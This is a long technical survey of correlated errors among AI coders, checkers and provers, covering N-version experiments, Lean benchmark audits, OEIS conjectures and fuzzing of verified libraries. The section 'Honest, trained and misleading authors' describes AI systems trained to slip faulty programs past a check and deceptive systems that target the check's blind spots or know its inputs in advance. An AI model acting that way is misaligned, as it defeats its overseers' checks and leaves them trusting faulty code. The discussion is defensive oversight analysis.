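People share errors even when they work separately. Engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a vote among the versions' outputs. In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and accepted a version only after it passed 200 random tests.

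On a million further random inputs, 23 of the versions were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two versions failed. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). One version from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on 936, including all 323 of those. Independent failures would have overlapped on 0.3 inputs on average.

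More than one programmer made the same mistake of forgetting that when three points lie on a straight line, the angle at one of them can be 180 degrees as well as 0. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or that compilers and tests catch individual slips but miss common misconceptions. They didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. They also warned that their result came from a single problem and didn't show that multiple versions were useless.

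*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems. Coding agents and models from several companies produced 48 acceptable versions in three programming languages. At least two versions failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently.

The most common mistake was again geometric. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has radius 13. Versions from different companies and in different programming languages made this mistake.

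When Ron and colleagues let three versions vote, the average number of failures still fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. But the benefit was much smaller than it would have been if the versions had failed independently, because a vote can't help on an input that two of the three versions get wrong.

### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer errors but become less useful as checks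 on each other.

Adding more models doesn't solve this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that they all failed on the same 5.2% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark. That figure rests on only 17 problems, and some of them might have faulty reference answers. But if every model is wrong on a problem, choosing among their answers can't produce the right one.

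Choosing a checker from a different model family helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 models that judged whether claims were true, reading the verdicts from the models' internal activity. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. However, the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another way of reading the verdicts, it was higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs. A more accurate checker can therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from another family.

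Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The overseer asks two models separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. The method misses every case in which both models consistently prefer the false claim.

### Tests that repeat the bug

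Reading faulty code makes a language model worse at testing it. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write programs and kept faulty ones whose faults were fairly hard to detect. Tests that a model wrote in the same conversation as its faulty program detected about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests it wrote in a new conversation from the task description alone.

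Giving the tester the description as well as the code raised the detection rate by only 1.9 percentage points over the code alone. Removing the code and keeping the description raised it by another 13.2 points. Asking the models to reason step by step or to verify their tests didn't remove the problem, and even deliberately vague descriptions worked better than showing the code. Most of the models were small, so detection rates may be higher for the strongest models of late 2026.

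Such tests can hinder later bug fixes. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted faults in 145 past changes to three large Python projects and asked a model to write tests for the changed code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests asserted the faulty behaviour, so they passed on the faulty code and would fail once someone fixed it. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault.

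Many test-writing tools would have discarded even these tests, because they keep a test only if it passes on the current code. Charoosaei and colleagues kept tests that still failed after the model had used up its repair attempts. After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the harmful tests still required the faulty behaviour.

### Honest, trained and misleading authors

The errors in these experiments were honest. An honest author may share a misconception with the checker, but doesn't deliberately choose errors that the check will miss. The check's past performance is therefore a reasonable guide to how it will perform. If it has missed 10% of a system's errors so far, it will probably miss about 10% of similar errors in future.

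Training a system to pass the check can make the check miss more of that system's errors. AI systems rewarded for passing a check have learned to pass it without serving its purpose. Suppose that 100 of a system's 1,000 programs are faulty and the check misses 10 of them. Of the 910 programs that pass, about 1% are faulty. If training teaches the system to get the other 90 faulty programs past the check without fixing them, all 1,000 pass and 10% of them are faulty. The check's miss rate on this system's errors has risen from 10% to 100%, even though the check hasn't changed.

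The overseer can detect this by using a second check that is kept out of training and counting how many programs pass the training check but fail the second one. If developers also train on the second check's results, it can no longer be used this way.

A deceptive AI system may choose errors that the check is likely to miss. A good record on earlier tasks is weak evidence against this, because the system may have behaved well only while errors brought it no advantage. Using another copy of the system as the tester is also risky, since the copy may be deceptive too. Exhaustive searches and proofs are more reliable, provided that the overseer chose the statement and the scope, because they cover every case in that scope regardless of what the system intended.

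Random testing gives a guarantee only for errors that don't depend on the sampler. After 10,000 passing tests, the bound from the section on random testing puts the failure rate below about 0.03%, assuming the program is fixed and the inputs are random. If the author knows the inputs before finishing the program, it could be right on those 10,000 inputs and wrong on all others, so the bound would not apply.

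Drawing the inputs after the author submits the program restores the bound, even against a hostile author. But the bound still applies only to that generator's inputs, and an author who knows which inputs the generator rarely produces could confine the errors to those.

### Separating the roles, and what it costs

Most importantly, a person should decide what the program should do or the theorem should state. *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* (Pant, 2026) proposes that "humans own the specification, and machines own the code and proof". *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) measured the value of a specification that comes from outside the AI system. In the experiment, a model wrote tests either from a list of rules or from a short request with instructions to look for invalid inputs and edge cases. The same model then used any failing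 tests to repair the code, within a limited number of attempts.

The final code was correct 38 percentage points more often with the rules. Tests based on the rules rejected no correct programs, while the other tests rejected 33% of them. The content of the rules mattered more than their format. The tester caught 27 of 30 bugs when given the same rules as an ordinary paragraph, but only two when it planned its tests without them.

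The drawback is that a person has to write the rules, or at least check them carefully. Haeri and Ghelichi found no benefit on algorithmic tasks whose descriptions were already precise, so the effort is best spent on requests that leave unusual cases open. People can also make mistakes in the specification, and these will affect the code, the tests and the proof.

If the tests are hidden from the author, the author can't fit the program to them. Haeri and Ghelichi judged the final programs with tests that no model had seen. But the author also can't use hidden failures to repair the code. If the overseer reports the failures, the tests gradually stop being hidden, and the overseer needs new ones. Generating new random inputs takes almost no effort, but the overseer has to think carefully to come up with new properties.

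The tester can also write down what to test before reading the code. In *Spec-Driven PBT*, Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared two agents that wrote property-based tests for 25 applications built by AI systems. The first agent listed properties from the requirements document before opening the code, while the second saw only the code. Together they found 169 likely bugs. Both agents found 70 of these, only the first found another 56, and only the second found the remaining 43.

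Both agents used the same model, so giving them different information was enough to make their findings differ. The agent that started with the requirements was better at finding violations of the intended workflow, and the other was better at finding inputs that the code couldn't handle. But in a separate comparison, an agent that had to finalize its list of properties before reading the code found fewer bugs than one that took them from the code. The same model also decided which failures were real bugs, so these counts depend on its judgement.

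A different kind of tool can remove other shared causes. Amazon's policy language Cedar, which controls who may access what, has a working version in Rust and a simpler reference version in Lean. Pant reports that developers run about 100 million random inputs through both every night and don't release a new version until the results agree. This requires maintaining two versions, and it can't catch a mistaken rule that both follow.

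Finally, the tester can work without knowing that the code has passed verification, as in one fuzzing experiment on a verified version of the compression library zlib. In an experiment by Shahriar and colleagues, *Trusting the Tool* (2026), labels such as "safe" or "vulnerable" influenced the verdicts of all eight models tested. The labels mainly changed how readily the models reported a problem, and had less effect on how well they told good code from bad. A tester who doesn't know what the proof covers may waste time on those parts, so the overseer could reveal the proof's coverage after a first blind search.

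### Whether a solver is already independent

A deterministic solver or a proof assistant's kernel can check for mistakes inside a proof without these precautions, barring faults in the kernel itself. Such a checker shares no training data with the author, and its result doesn't depend on who wrote the formula.

However, the solver checks only the question it is given. If the AI system overlooked the word "leftmost" in both the program and the specification, the solver will correctly prove that the program meets the specification. Even a reliable solver will miss every error of this kind. The same problem arises if the AI system chooses a precondition that excludes the difficult inputs, or a scope too small to contain a counterexample.

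The solver therefore makes independence much easier to achieve, because only the statement and what it depends on still need independent review. When experts have already vetted these, as with the Riemann hypothesis, the objection is nearly correct. It is weakest when one AI system writes the specification and the program in the same session and then reports that the solver found no counterexample.

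## Results in mathematics

Developers of AI provers measure progress with collections of formal problems, many of them translated into Lean by language models. Simple counterexample searches have found dozens of false statements in these collections, and stronger searches have refuted open conjectures. But a faulty translation is often still a true statement, so a counterexample search can't detect the error.

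### An audit of five Lean benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over 13 released versions of five benchmarks. The versions contain 10,318 problems in total, although many problems appear in more than one version. The checkers raised 4,833 warnings and mechanically confirmed a defect in 398 cases.

Half of the confirmed defects, 199, were axioms in ProverBench. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a prover can "solve" a problem stated as one by citing it. Another 79 were statements with counterexamples, and the remaining 120 include vacuous theorems.

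The basic counterexample search used Lean's decision procedures where they applied and tried small cases, such as integers from −10 to 10 and short lists. One of the decision procedures relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, so some refutations may have a slightly weaker guarantee than a kernel-checked proof.

| Version | Problems | Warnings | Confirmed defects | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
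| FormalMath, full | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 | 55 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 | 5 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 | 5 |
| ProofNet, corrected | 371 | 67 | 1 | 1 |
| miniF2F, early Lean 4 version | 488 | 79 | 13 | 5 |
| miniF2F, later Lean 4 version | 488 | 135 | 6 | 0 |
| All 13 versions | 10,318 | 4,833 | 398 | 79 |

The search found about one counterexample for every hundred problems in FormalMath. After people corrected the statements, counterexamples fell from five to one in ProofNet and from five to none in one Lean version of miniF2F. But warnings for that version rose from 79 to 135, so the number of warnings is a poor measure of how many statements are wrong.

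### Lean's conventions for arithmetic

About 3,400 of the warnings concern arithmetic. A function in Lean has to return a value for every input of the right type, so Lean and Mathlib assign a value where ordinary mathematics leaves the result undefined. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero. Any number divided by zero is 0, and the square root of −1 is also 0. Division of whole numbers drops the remainder, so 1/4 is 0. These conventions can change what a statement means, though they don't create contradictions.

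For a − b with natural numbers, a checker tries to prove b ≤ a from the hypotheses, and for a/b it tries to prove that b isn't zero. It warns only if the proof fails. Ammanamanchi and colleagues labelled 55 such warnings from ProverBench by hand. The condition was missing in 42 cases. In the other 13 it was present in a form that the checker didn't detect, for example in the definition of a type of positive numbers.

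A formal statement can be false because it uses the wrong type of number. One problem asks on which day t, from 1 to 6, the expression t² − 12t + 180 equals 160, and the answer is day 2. The Lean version uses natural numbers, where subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. This makes t² − 12t equal 0 on all six days, so the expression always equals 180. The claim that it equals 160 exactly when t = 2 is therefore false, and a search of the six values finds the counterexample t = 2.

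Another problem compares the set M of numbers a² + 1 with the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. Since b² − 4b + 5 = (b − 2)² + 1, N is {1, 2, 5, 10, …}, which contains 1 and every element of M = {2, 5, 10, …}. In Lean's natural numbers, however, b = 1, 2, 3 and 4 all give 5, so N becomes {5, 10, 17, …} and lies inside M. The number 2 refutes the claim that M lies inside N, but confirming this requires a short proof that no b gives 2, because b has infinitely many possible values.

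The third example is vacuous. It concerns a sequence in which, for every positive n, the terms a_d over all divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ. The Lean version also requires this for n = 0. Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. No sequence can therefore satisfy the hypothesis, so a counterexample search finds nothing.

A search of small numbers can miss a counterexample that is obvious to a person. In an early CombiBench problem, 997 points in the plane were supposed to have at least 1,991 different midpoints, but the points weren't required to be distinct. If they all coincide, there is only one midpoint. A program that tries only small integers and short lists doesn't find this counterexample because it never builds a collection of 997 points.

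### How many statements are unfaithful

These counts don't give the true number of unfaithful statements, because many warnings are harmless, many problems appear several times, and the checkers can't detect a true statement that is weaker than the original problem.

Language models can compare the two. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 about six kinds of error in each problem in a test set, which made 552 judgements. It found 91% of the labelled errors, but only 24% of its warnings were right. Together with its overall accuracy of 54.6%, these rates imply that it raised roughly 320 warnings, of which fewer than 80 were right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87% of the errors, and 30% of its warnings were right. The researchers chose problems with known errors, so their results don't measure how common errors are in the benchmarks.

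Newer models still accept Lean statements that are too weak and reject correct ones. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) cites tests in which a model judged whether Lean code had formalised a claim. In 17.9% of the cases where Gemini 3.8 Flash answered yes, the Lean statement was weaker than the claim. GPT-6 Sol never made this mistake, but it recognised only 52.4% of the claims that the code had formalised.

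Faulty statements can make benchmark scores too low or too high. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with confirmed defects that made them unprovable, and two AI provers solved none of them. After the researchers repaired the statements, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Repairing ProofNet lowered the provers' scores because its weak statements had been too easy.

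### Trying to prove and disprove every statement

A stronger search has an AI prover try to prove both the statement and its negation. Google DeepMind trained its prover AlphaProof this way, on about 80 million statements that software had translated into Lean. If a translation error makes a statement false, the prover can still learn from disproving it.

AlphaProof also helps to audit a public collection of research problems. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau et al., 2026) describes 7,559 Lean statements, of which 1,642 are open conjectures. AlphaProof and other provers regularly try to prove and disprove them, and people who inspect the results mostly find mistakes in the statements. A sudden solution to a long-open problem is therefore a reason to check that the Lean statement is correct.

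One of the problems comes from a list by the mathematician Ben Green. He asks whether, given two sets A and B of whole numbers from 1 to N, each with at least N^0.49 elements, some element of A plus some element of B must be composite. The first Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards. That version is false, because for N = 1 both sets can be {1}, and the only sum is 2, which is prime. The counterexample doesn't answer Green's question, which is about large N.

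By November 2026, contributors had fixed 291 unfaithful statements.

| Cause | Statements fixed |
|---|---|
| The translation misrepresented the source, for example by dropping a hypothesis | 140 |
| The translator overlooked how Lean represents numbers or other objects | 103 |
| The source left a convention unstated | 23 |
| The problem had changed as later texts repeated it | 15 |
| Lean read the notation differently from what the translator intended | 9 |
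| The source contained a mathematical error | 1 |

Not all of these are disproofs. Human reviewers, language models and outside mathematicians also look for errors, and the collection includes 2,144 small test statements. One definition of a polynomial with odd coefficients required the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every i. Every coefficient above a polynomial's degree is 0, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition. Testing it on 1 + x would have exposed the problem.

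Firsching and colleagues later audited a fixed set of 100 statements from the collection and found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Seven differed slightly from the source but were at least as hard to prove, four were unprovable as written, and three were weaker than intended. A counterexample search could therefore have exposed at most four of the 14.

In ten runs at each of two search budgets, AlphaProof disproved none of the 100 statements, not even those four. This doesn't mean that it usually misses false statements, because provers had been testing the collection for months and contributors had corrected the known errors. The remaining errors were therefore more likely to be of a kind that AlphaProof misses. The same selection occurs when an AI system tests its conjectures before submitting them, as the Equational Theories Project illustrated earlier.

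Correcting statements in advance helps when someone announces a major result. Contributors had written the Jacobian conjecture in Lean before Alpöge posted the counterexample, so a proof that the counterexample works could use the existing statement. OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, also uses the collection's statement, changing only notation and similar details.

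### Open conjectures about integer sequences

The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) contains many open conjectures. Researchers at Google DeepMind had Gemini select 500 that seemed interesting but not famous, and a Gemini-based agent translated them into Lean. Eight were dropped for technical reasons, leaving 492. These are less prone to translation errors than most research mathematics because they generally involve only integers and elementary operations.

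DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus resolved 44 of the 492 conjectures, proving either the conjecture or its negation in each case. In this system, Gemini writes and revises incomplete proofs and can pass individual steps to AlphaProof. People reviewed all 44 results and found no translation errors.

In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave the same conjectures to general language models with a few simple tools. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 (30%) with a limit of $50 per conjecture, and Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 of a random sample of 100 with a limit of $200. Together, the models resolved 153 conjectures. Of the 100 that cost the most to resolve, they proved 76 and disproved 24.

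Some of the refuted conjectures had small counterexamples. In 2015 Zhi-Wei Sun made a conjecture about the sum of 1/(d + k) over all divisors d of n. Part of it was that, for any fixed k, this sum has a different fractional part for every n. But when k = 31, the sum is the same for n = 5 and n = 1,829:

- The divisors of 5 are 1 and 5, which give 1/32 + 1/36.
- The divisors of 1,829 are 1, 31, 59 and 1,829, which give 1/32 + 1/62 + 1/90 + 1/1,860.

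The last three fractions add up to 1/36, so both sums equal 17/288. Computing the sum for every k up to 31 and every n up to 1,829 takes fewer than 60,000 calculations, so someone could have refuted this conjecture with a short program as soon as Sun proposed it.

Other counterexamples are far too large to find by trying numbers in order. The deficiency of a number is twice the number minus the sum of its divisors. The divisors of 12 are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, and their deficiencies are 1, 1, 2, 1, 0 and −4, which add up to 1. In 2017 Robert Israel conjectured that 1 and 12 are the only numbers with this total. Another is

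2¹⁴ × 4,409 × 458,009 = 33,085,221,781,504.

For a product of prime powers, one can calculate the total from the factors alone. Here it is

2 × 32,767 × 4,410 × 458,010 − 65,519 × 4,411 × 458,011 = 1.

A search can therefore look for suitable combinations of primes instead of checking 33 trillion numbers one by one.

A disproof doesn't always identify what is wrong. One conjecture said that, in the long run, half of a sequence's terms are even, and that infinitely many neighbouring terms differ by 1. The disproof shows that these two claims can't both be true, but not which one is false.

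A model's failure to resolve a conjecture is only weak evidence about whether the conjecture is true. The share of conjectures resolved rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending, with no clear sign of levelling off at $200.

### Proofs of statements that say too little

Adamczewski used the translations without checking them again and expects some to be wrong. Some of the 24 disproofs may therefore refute only the Lean version of a conjecture. A recheck of Opus 4.8's results with comparator, the tool described earlier, reduced the model's total from 147 to 144. Comparator did not confirm the solutions to five conjectures whose Lean versions had an unusual defect, but it accepted two proofs that the first checker had rejected after running out of resources.

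At least two accepted proofs are worthless for another reason: the Lean statements they prove are true by definition. One conjecture concerns the largest number of regions that n pentagrams can create in the plane. The Lean version replaces the arrangements of pentagrams with plain numbers and defines the number of regions so that it can't exceed the conjectured maximum, so the proof involves no geometry. The other conjecture is that a sequence matches one from a published figure, apart from a possible shift. The Lean version defines the figure's sequence as a copy of the first. Because both Lean statements are true, no counterexample search could have detected these errors.

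Larger projects can also accept proofs that don't establish the full claim. Contributors to the online platform Prove2Me are formalising work on algorithms that multiply n-digit numbers in fewer than about n log n steps. Mickus and Petkevičius audited the project's ten main goals in November 2026. The platform had marked five of them "Proved". Three of those proofs established the full claim, but the other two covered only fixed numerical cases.

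### From a false conjecture to a formal proof

Counterexamples can also rule out false conjectures while researchers are still looking for the right one. In *An Equidistribution Conjecture for Quotient-Closed and Submodule-Closed Subcategories*, Enomoto (2026) describes how one AI system proposed a false conjecture and another refuted it.

The conjecture is about modules, which are structures similar to vector spaces. For the algebras it covers, every module is a combination of finitely many basic ones. Enomoto counts two kinds of collections of these basic modules. A quotient-closed collection contains every basic module obtainable from its members by taking quotients, and a submodule-closed collection contains every basic module obtainable by taking submodules.

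A simple example has three basic modules, S, T and P, where P contains S and the quotient of P by S is T. A quotient-closed collection that contains P must also contain T, while a submodule-closed one must also contain S. The quotient-closed collections are

{}, {S}, {T}, {S, T}, {P, T} and {S, T, P}.

There are 1, 2, 2 and 1 of these with zero, one, two and three members. The submodule-closed collections have the same counts.

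Claude Fable 5 first conjectured that, if there are N basic modules, the number of quotient-closed collections of size i equals the number of submodule-closed collections of size N − i. GPT-5.5 quickly found a counterexample. Fable 5 then conjectured that the number of quotient-closed collections of size i equals the number of submodule-closed collections of the same size. The example above can't distinguish between these conjectures, because the list 1, 2, 2, 1 is the same in reverse.

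The second conjecture has held in much larger tests. One algebra with 140 basic modules has more than six billion quotient-closed collections, and the counts agree for all 141 sizes. Enomoto's paper also proves the conjecture for every algebra over an algebraically closed field, such as the complex numbers, that has at most nine basic modules. The general conjecture remains unproved.

AI systems wrote the first versions of most of the proofs, and several AI reviews missed gaps in the arguments for collections of size three and four. GPT-5.6 Sol found these gaps on the second day of translating the paper into Lean, and then repaired them. Because the results were correct, a counterexample search could not have revealed the gaps.

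GPT-5.6 Sol finished the first complete Lean version on 7 August 2026. Two days later, a comparison with the manuscript showed that this version was still weaker than the paper, because two parts of the main theorem relied on extra hypotheses that didn't follow from the paper's assumptions. Further work removed these hypotheses by 10 August.

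## Results in software verification

A program with a machine-checked proof can still fail, because the proof covers only part of the software that runs. Testers of two verified programs, the compression library lean-zip and the C compiler CompCert, found faults only outside the verified code. Most AI-written code has no proof, so its overseers depend on tests, which incorrect programs often pass.

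### Fuzzing a verified compression library

Ten AI agents, working without human help, converted the compression library zlib from C to Lean and proved the result correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent attacked this library, lean-zip, in April 2026. One of lean-zip's main theorems is

decompressSingle (compress data level) = .ok data

for every compression level and every byte array smaller than 1024 × 1024 × 1024 bytes. In other words, compressing data and then decompressing it succeeds and returns the original.

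The theorem covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, so it doesn't constrain what the decompressor does with a damaged or malicious file. It doesn't require compression to make files smaller, so two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it. It also sets no limit on memory or running time. Other checks fill some of these gaps. According to Lean's website, the converted library passed the test suite, and lean-zip has further proofs about the compression format and checksums.

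Before the attack, the experimenter removed all theorems, specifications and documentation, so that the agent wouldn't give up early on code it believed was bug-free. The experimenter also removed an optional link to the original C library, which left only Lean code to attack.

The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel on six parts of the library, including ZIP extraction, gzip decompression and compression. It started them from 359 sample files, added tools that detect memory errors, and hand-wrote 48 files that imitated known attacks on zlib. In about 19 hours the fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times. They found no memory fault in the verified code, but the campaign exposed two bugs elsewhere.

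The more serious fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum doesn't fit in 64 bits and wraps around to 23, much like the overflow in the averaging program described earlier. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, but the caller can write far more. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the fault by declaring an enormous size in its header. The fault affected all versions of Lean 4 up to that point.

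The other bug was in lean-zip's own archive parser, which had no proofs. The parser didn't compare the size declared in the header with the real size of the file. If a tiny file's header declared a size of several exabytes, the program tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. The same missing check let the malicious ZIP file reach the fault in the runtime. Proving that the parser accepts only plausible sizes would have prevented files from triggering either bug this way, but other Lean programs would still have been exposed to the runtime fault.

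The absence of memory faults can be credited only partly to the proofs. Lean prevents many memory errors in any program, verified or not, and the agent credited Lean's type system in its own assessment of the code. In addition, the reported results concern crashes and memory errors, while the theorem is about getting the right data back.

A later version of the theorem on Lean's website replaces the fixed size limit with a maximum output size that the caller chooses. It still covers only files from lean-zip's own compressor, so it wouldn't have exposed either bug.

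### A verified compiler and a tested model

A 2011 experiment compared verified and unverified code within one program, the C compiler CompCert. CompCert's developers had proved in Rocq that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists it among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. Researchers tested CompCert with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. If two compilers' versions of the same program print different results, at least one compiler is wrong.

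Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation stages but found some in the front end, which had no proof. This is better evidence for the value of proof than the lean-zip experiment, because Csmith tested for wrong results, which CompCert's proof rules out.

Amazon uses both proof and testing to check its policy language Cedar. The developers prove theorems about a simple Lean model of Cedar, for example that a policy forbidding a request always overrides one that permits it. They test the production version, written in Rust, rather than proving theorems about it. The nightly random tests described earlier compare its results with the model's, and ordinary property-based tests cover the parts of the Rust code that the model leaves out.

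In a 2024 paper, Cedar's developers reported that while carrying out proofs they had found four bugs, all in the validator, which checks policies for mistakes before anyone uses them. Random testing found another 21 in various parts of the system. Neither method could have replaced the other, because the proofs examined the design, as written in the model, while the tests examined the production code. The higher count for testing therefore doesn't show that it is the stronger method.

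### Proofs for 123 existing libraries

Proofs about compiled code remove the need to trust a compiler or runtime. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that, in a project with the company Theorem, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. By comparison, verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years.

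The properties Claude proved came from existing tests. The libraries are part of Google's fuzzing project OSS-Fuzz, so they already had small test programs that pass an arbitrary input to the library (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). A fuzzer uses these programs to look for an input that causes a crash, whereas Claude proved that no input below a certain size causes one.

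EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs about 239 test programs on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. The proofs establish that each program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. There are roughly 2 to the power of half a billion possible inputs, so fuzzing could never check them all.

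The work also exposed bugs that had gone undetected for years, and Claude sometimes had to patch a library before it could complete the proof. A proof attempt can therefore serve as a counterexample search, because it may get stuck on a case where the program fails. The fault in Lean's runtime would have stopped such a proof, since a 156-byte input caused a memory error.

However, the theorems are narrow. A decompression library that returned an empty file for every input would satisfy them. They don't cover functions that the test programs never call, or multithreaded programs. They apply only to the library compiled for RISC-V, which most laptops and servers don't use, because compiling it for another processor produces different code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the companies believe is the first published proof of this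 type for a complete Linux program on x86, which is much more common than RISC-V and harder to model.

Smith puts the length of Claude's proofs at 180 million lines, while Keles (2026) mentions a billion lines of Rocq in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Either way, people have to check only the theorems and the model of the processor and operating system. Keles points out that "formally verified" can mean very different things. The proofs for lean-zip cover correct output but assume that the runtime works, whereas the proofs for the 123 libraries extend to the machine code but don't cover correct output.

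### Wrong programs that pass their tests

Developers usually measure an AI system's coding ability by counting the programs that pass a fixed set of tests. *ai coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* collects evidence that these counts are too high:

- When researchers expanded the tests of HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python tasks, about a third of the solutions that had passed before now failed.
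- An audit of SWE-Bench, which uses real bug reports from open-source projects, flagged 55% of the supposedly solved tasks it examined as suspicious.
- Another group added tests to SWE-Bench, found 92 wrong patches that had passed, and concluded that leaderboard scores were 6 to 7 points too high.

These figures show that passing a benchmark's tests can be weak evidence of correctness. They aren't estimates of how often current systems fail, because a "suspicious" solution isn't necessarily wrong and older models wrote many of the solutions.

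*ai coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* argues that better tests won't fix AI coding benchmarks. Each new set of tests catches some wrong programs, but it is still finite, and developers then train models to pass it. Training may therefore favour passing the tests over being correct. The paper proposes giving each task a formal specification and requiring a proof that the program meets it.

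One of the paper's examples comes from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A derangement of a list is a rearrangement in which no position keeps its original value. SymPy's derangement generator compared each candidate with the sorted list instead of the original. For the list [1, 0], it accepted the candidate [1, 0], because both positions differ from the sorted list [0, 1]. But this candidate is identical to the original list, so it isn't a derangement. The project's tests missed the bug, but a one-line formal specification exposes it.

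The example is a better argument for specifications than for proofs. A property-based test of the same specification would find a counterexample almost immediately, since a list of two numbers is enough. The paper acknowledges that the specification is too weak on its own, because a program that rejects every candidate would satisfy it.

The paper's own experiments also don't show how often tests pass wrong programs. On Verina, Claude Opus 4.6 could neither prove nor disprove the correctness of most programs that passed their tests. GPT-5.1 proved 35 of its 189 programs correct and left 101 undecided. Neither model proved that any program that passed its tests was wrong, and every undecided program the researchers inspected was correct, so the experiments mainly measured the limits of the provers.

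*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 solved 95% of 423 tasks that required a Lean program and a proof that it met a given specification. The system could search Mathlib and call the model up to 50 times per task. The tasks differ from those in Verina, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable, but the objection that models can't write such proofs is now much weaker.

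### Specifications from language models

If proofs become easy to produce, more depends on the specification. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked six models to write Rocq specifications for the 164 tasks in HumanEval. Each specification had to accept a set of correct outputs, about 756 per task on average. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best prover among the six models, tried to prove in Rocq that the specification accepted each output.

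| Author of the specifications | Proved to accept the first correct output | Proved to accept all correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 124 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 100 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 76 | 25 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7 | 2 |

Experts had written and reviewed the specifications in the first row, yet only 50 of the 164 passed, largely because Gemini couldn't find the proofs. A failed proof is therefore weak evidence that a specification is wrong, which is a reason to read the other rows cautiously. The most common definite error was that many specifications didn't compile, often because the model mixed up Rocq's different types of number.

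Yang and colleagues also tested each specification on ten wrong outputs. No specification that had accepted all the correct outputs was proved to accept a wrong one. By contrast, weak specifications were common for the C programs and Verina tasks described earlier. Yang and colleagues suggest that their own tasks were so simple that they left little room for weak specifications. But they counted a wrong output as rejected whenever the prover failed to show that the specification accepts it, so the test may have missed some weaknesses.

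One specification by Claude 4.5 Opus was too strong. The task is to return the first of the longest strings in a list. To express "first", the specification requires every position of the returned string to be no later than every position of any longest string. This works for ["a", "b"], because "a" occurs only at position 0. But in ["a", "a"], the correct output "a" occurs at positions 0 and 1, so the specification requires 1 ≤ 0, which is false. No other output satisfies the specification either, because it also requires the output to be in the list.

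No program can meet this specification, however good the prover. The same problem occurs whenever the first longest string appears again later in the list. To find such a case, a search can look for a valid input that has no acceptable output:

∃x ∀y ¬R′(x, y),

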